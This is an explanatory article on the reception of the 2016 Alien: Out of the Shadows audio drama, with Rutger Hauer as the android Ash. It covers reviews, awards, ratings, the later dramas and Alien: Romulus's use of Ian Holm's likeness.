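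Corporal Hicks called the casting "just ingenious" because an actor who had played one of Scott's artificial people was now playing another. He recommended the drama as essential listening for all *Alien* fans and had only minor complaints about the acting. Lefkow seemed to say "Nostroma" in a few early scenes, and Drysdale's accent was inconsistent.

Two years earlier, Corporal Hicks had given Lebbon's novel 7.3 out of 10. He enjoyed it, but wished Lebbon had made Ash "an increasingly menacing presence". The drama did this, though Maggs could have made that choice without knowing about the criticism, because he had to give Ash a voice anyway and had good reason to use a voice like Hauer's often.

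Jason Abbey, reviewing the novel in The Movie Waffler's *Book Review*, called Ash "prissy" and compared him to Dick Dastardly, the cartoon racing driver whose elaborate traps always fail. The comparison is unkind but has some basis, since Ash's plans do fail. No critic made the same joke about Hauer's Ash in the audio drama, which suggests that his performance gave the schemes some of the seriousness Abbey found lacking in the novel.

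Praise for the character is hard to separate from affection for the actor. The HorrorGeekLife reviewer (2016), who gave the drama 4.5 stars out of 5, named Hauer as one of the biggest reasons to buy it but declined to reveal his role. The reviewer was also so sure that Sigourney Weaver was playing Ripley that they needed half an hour of searching online to settle the question.

The magazine AudioFile gave the drama an Earphones Award, its prize for exceptional audiobooks. AudioFile's review (2016) praised Lefkow's "mature, sarcastic tone" and the sound design, including the ship's creaking. It listed Hauer first in the cast but did not mention Ash. The review is a single paragraph and its plot summary stops when Ripley's shuttle arrives, so the critic may have left Ash out only to avoid spoiling a surprise.

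### Did the story need Ripley?

Corporal Hicks used the term "big red button" for the device that would put Ripley back where she has to be for *Aliens*. He knew such devices from *Stargate* tie-in novels, but most earlier *Alien* books had told separate stories and didn't need one. He spent much of Lebbon's novel looking for the author's "get-out clause", which distracted him.

He liked how Lebbon wrote Ripley but thought the plot would have lost little without her. Her main contribution is that she has met an alien before. He argued that the miners could have learned the same lessons themselves in the period the novel skips between the infested dropship's arrival and hers. Abbey was harsher, and thought Lebbon had tied the story in "Gordian knots" to fit Ripley in and reduced the miners to "faceless cyphers", with only Hoop making any impression.

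The argument works better for the mining plot than for Ash. He is there because he travels in Ripley's shuttle, and nobody else on the *Marion* has dealt with him before. Without her he would also lose the attachment that makes him more than a company agent.

Wendy Browne, reviewing the drama for Women Write About Comics, found Hauer "chilling" and praised the whole cast, but the story disappointed her. She suggested it might have been easier to accept if it had involved only Ash as "the ghost in the machine", still trying to carry out Special Order 937.

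Such a version could have left Ripley asleep in the *Narcissus* while Ash worked on the miners, so she would have had nothing to forget. But it would have lost the scenes between her and Ash, and the one character who knows from the start what he is capable of. Lebbon was not free to write it anyway, because Fox had told him to use Ripley.

The story can still be suspenseful even though Ripley is certain to survive, because the films guarantee only her survival. One listener who reviewed the drama on Audible's British site complained that the need to respect the films made "some important plot points easy to anticipate". But Corporal Hicks found the last pages of the novel tense because he knew Ripley had to end up alone in the shuttle and he wanted Hoop to live.

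That kind of suspense depends on caring about Hoop, and the drama has less time to make listeners care. Browne felt that Ripley left Hoop "in the dust" as soon as she woke, but Corporal Hicks loved the character even more because of Corey Johnson's performance. Hicks had already read the novel, which gives Hoop a fuller past, so some of his affection may have come from the book.

### The memory wipe

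Critics disagreed most sharply about the ending, in which Ripley loses her memory of everything that has happened on the *Marion*. Browne called it a "cop-out" and wrote that the story was "erasing itself, even before it had begun". She had just read the novelization of *Aliens* and spent hours with a fan encyclopedia, and she conceded that the drama might work for someone new to the series.

Unsworth expected purists to object to Lebbon's "audacity" in waking Ripley at all, but he thought the solution "elegant and believable" and respectful of the films. This doesn't really answer Browne, who objected that avoiding any contradiction with *Aliens* left Ripley exactly as she was at the start. The plot can therefore feel pointless to someone who knows *Aliens* well, even though it fits neatly between the two films.

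Corporal Hicks's opinion is the most useful here because he judged the ending in both the novel and the drama. He found it logical and believable in Lebbon's novel, where Ripley takes charge, grows in confidence and destroys a nest of eggs, but then breaks down under nightmares about Amanda until she can barely keep going. He was pleased to see a story show that meeting the aliens could do someone lasting harm. Maggs cut most of this, and Corporal Hicks found the drama's resolution less believable because of it. If he is right, the memory wipe was a sound enough idea, and the drama's mistake was to shorten the nightmares.

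Maggs had a case for cutting back Ripley's visions. Abbey had found them distracting in the novel, since they came at the worst possible moments and began before Ripley was injured, and Maggs was short of time. But he also expanded Ash's part, so the scenes that made the ending convincing may have been cut to make room for some of what the critics enjoyed most.

Some listeners liked the drama. One Audible reviewer thought the detour helpfully explained why Ripley had drifted for so long before anyone found her. Another had doubts about the use of Ripley when reading the novel on its release, but ended up wanting a film of it. A less satisfied listener, who proposed "When bad androids get worse" as a tagline for a film version, objected that the story came together too quickly near the end.

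### Awards and ratings

The drama won Excellence in Production at the Audie Awards, the American prizes for audiobooks, according to the Audio Publishers Association's *2017 Audie Awards* (2017). It beat five other productions, including *Battlefield Earth* and *The Secret History of Twin Peaks*. It was also a finalist for Audio Drama, Original Work, Excellence in Design and Excellence in Marketing.

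Accounts of the awards vary because people cite different categories. The actor Andrew James Spooner, who appeared in one of the sequels, mentions on his website that the drama was nominated for best audio drama, while Audible advertises its win in another category. Both are correct, but the drama lost the best audio drama award to *In the Embers*, by Brian Price and Jerry Stearns.

Hauer was not a finalist for Best Male Narrator, but all the finalists were solo readers, so his absence does not reflect on his performance as Ash. The drama won its prize for the production as a whole, so the award is better evidence for Maggs's methods than for any one performance.

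Listeners were enthusiastic too. In April 2025, Audible's British site showed 2,329 overall ratings, of which 1,749, or 75%, were five stars. Only 39 were one or two stars. Listeners can also rate the performance and the story separately, and about 83% of performance ratings were five stars, compared with 69% of story ratings.

The overall score is less impressive than it looks because the raters chose to listen to the drama and then chose to rate it. Many were already fans of the films. People who disliked *Alien* would probably never have started, and those who gave up after two episodes may not have voted. The gap between the performance and story scores is more informative because much the same people gave both, and it agrees with Browne's view that the cast was good and the plot weaker. There is no separate score for Ash.

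The novel has lower ratings than the drama. It averages 3.82 out of 5 from about 13,000 ratings on the book-rating site Goodreads, while the drama averages about 4.7 on Audible's British site. The difference is weak evidence that Maggs improved on the book, because the two sites have different users with different rating habits and the Goodreads figure combines 49 editions.

### The later dramas

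Simpson ended his review by hoping for a series, and two more dramas followed. Audible released Maggs's versions of Christopher Golden's *River of Pain* on 26 April 2017 and James A. Moore's *Sea of Sorrows* on 26 April 2018, according to its page for the three dramas.

*River of Pain* takes place mostly among the colonists of LV-426, the moon where the *Nostromo*'s crew found the alien. Alexander Siddig plays Dr Reese, one of a group of scientists who hope to capture an alien alive "despite whatever human cost that incurs", as he put it in Den of Geek's *Alexander Siddig interview*. Reese has much the same job as Ash, but he wasn't programmed to do it. Siddig also said that on the first day the actors sat round a boardroom table, chatting and reading scenes. About halfway through, he asked whether this was a rehearsal, and Maggs told him he was recording it all.

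*Sea of Sorrows* returns to LV-178, the planetoid where Hoop's crew had their mine, about 300 years later. Simpson gave it 9 out of 10 in Sci-Fi Bulletin's review and enjoyed its flashbacks to the first two dramas. He also noted that Maggs explained why technology had hardly advanced in three centuries. Such slow progress may mean that Ash, a program 37 years out of date, is less outmatched by newer computers. But the full cast list on Spooner's website does not include Hauer, so Ash apparently does not return.

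Maggs then left the Titan novels for an unused film script. *Alien III*, which Audible released on 30 May 2019 for the first film's fortieth anniversary, adapts a sequel to *Aliens* that the novelist William Gibson wrote in 1987. Michael Biehn returned as the marine Hicks and Lance Henriksen as Bishop, so this time the synthetic kept his original voice. The music was Hannigan's fourth score for the series, according to "James Hannigan's *Alien III*". Hauer, who died that July, never returned to Maggs's series, though Unsworth had hoped *Out of the Shadows* would lead him to do more audio work.

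### Rook

Ian Holm's face returned to the series in 2024 in Fede Álvarez's film *Alien: Romulus*, which, like the drama, takes place between *Alien* and *Aliens*. The film's damaged android has Holm's features but is a different synthetic from Ash, called Rook. Álvarez told the Los Angeles Times that Rook and Ash have only "the likeness" in common.

Álvarez's script always had half an android in it, and he chose the face later. He and his team went through the synthetics of the earlier films and settled on Holm as "the only one who hadn't reappeared". Holm hadn't, but Ash had returned eight years earlier in Maggs's drama, played by a different actor. Álvarez used Holm's likeness for a different character.

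Holm had died in 2020, and some viewers called the result "digital necromancy". Álvarez replied that Holm's widow and children had agreed to it, and that he had not done it to avoid paying an actor, which would have been much cheaper. Puppeteers worked a mechanical model of Holm, which did 80 to 90% of the job depending on the shot, and artists improved the eyes and mouth afterwards. The actor Daniel Betts performed the part on set, and the filmmakers used generative AI to make his voice sound more like Holm's. Álvarez was not fully satisfied with the effects, and admitted to Empire that "we just ran out of time in post-production to get it right". They were improved for the home release.

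Maggs had a much easier task in 2016, since he needed only a voice.

The series has since moved towards gentler machines. *A terrifying tour of the expanding Alien Universe*, from Australia's University of the Sunshine Coast, contrasts the "sinister and ruthless" Ash of the first film with the synthetics of *Romulus*, *Predator: Badlands* and *Alien: Earth*, who are mostly younger and more sympathetic. It connects the change with the arrival of AI in everyday life. Hauer's Ash had already acquired some feelings in 2016, but they did not benefit the people around him.

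No film, series or anniversary coverage from 2025 or 2026 appears to refer to the drama, and writers on AI do not appear to have discussed it. It still finds listeners. Audible's British site was selling it for £19.99 in the summer of 2026. One reviewer there, who had owned it for a long time before listening, enjoyed the "sadistic relish" in Hauer's voice and wanted to play *Alien: Isolation* again afterwards.
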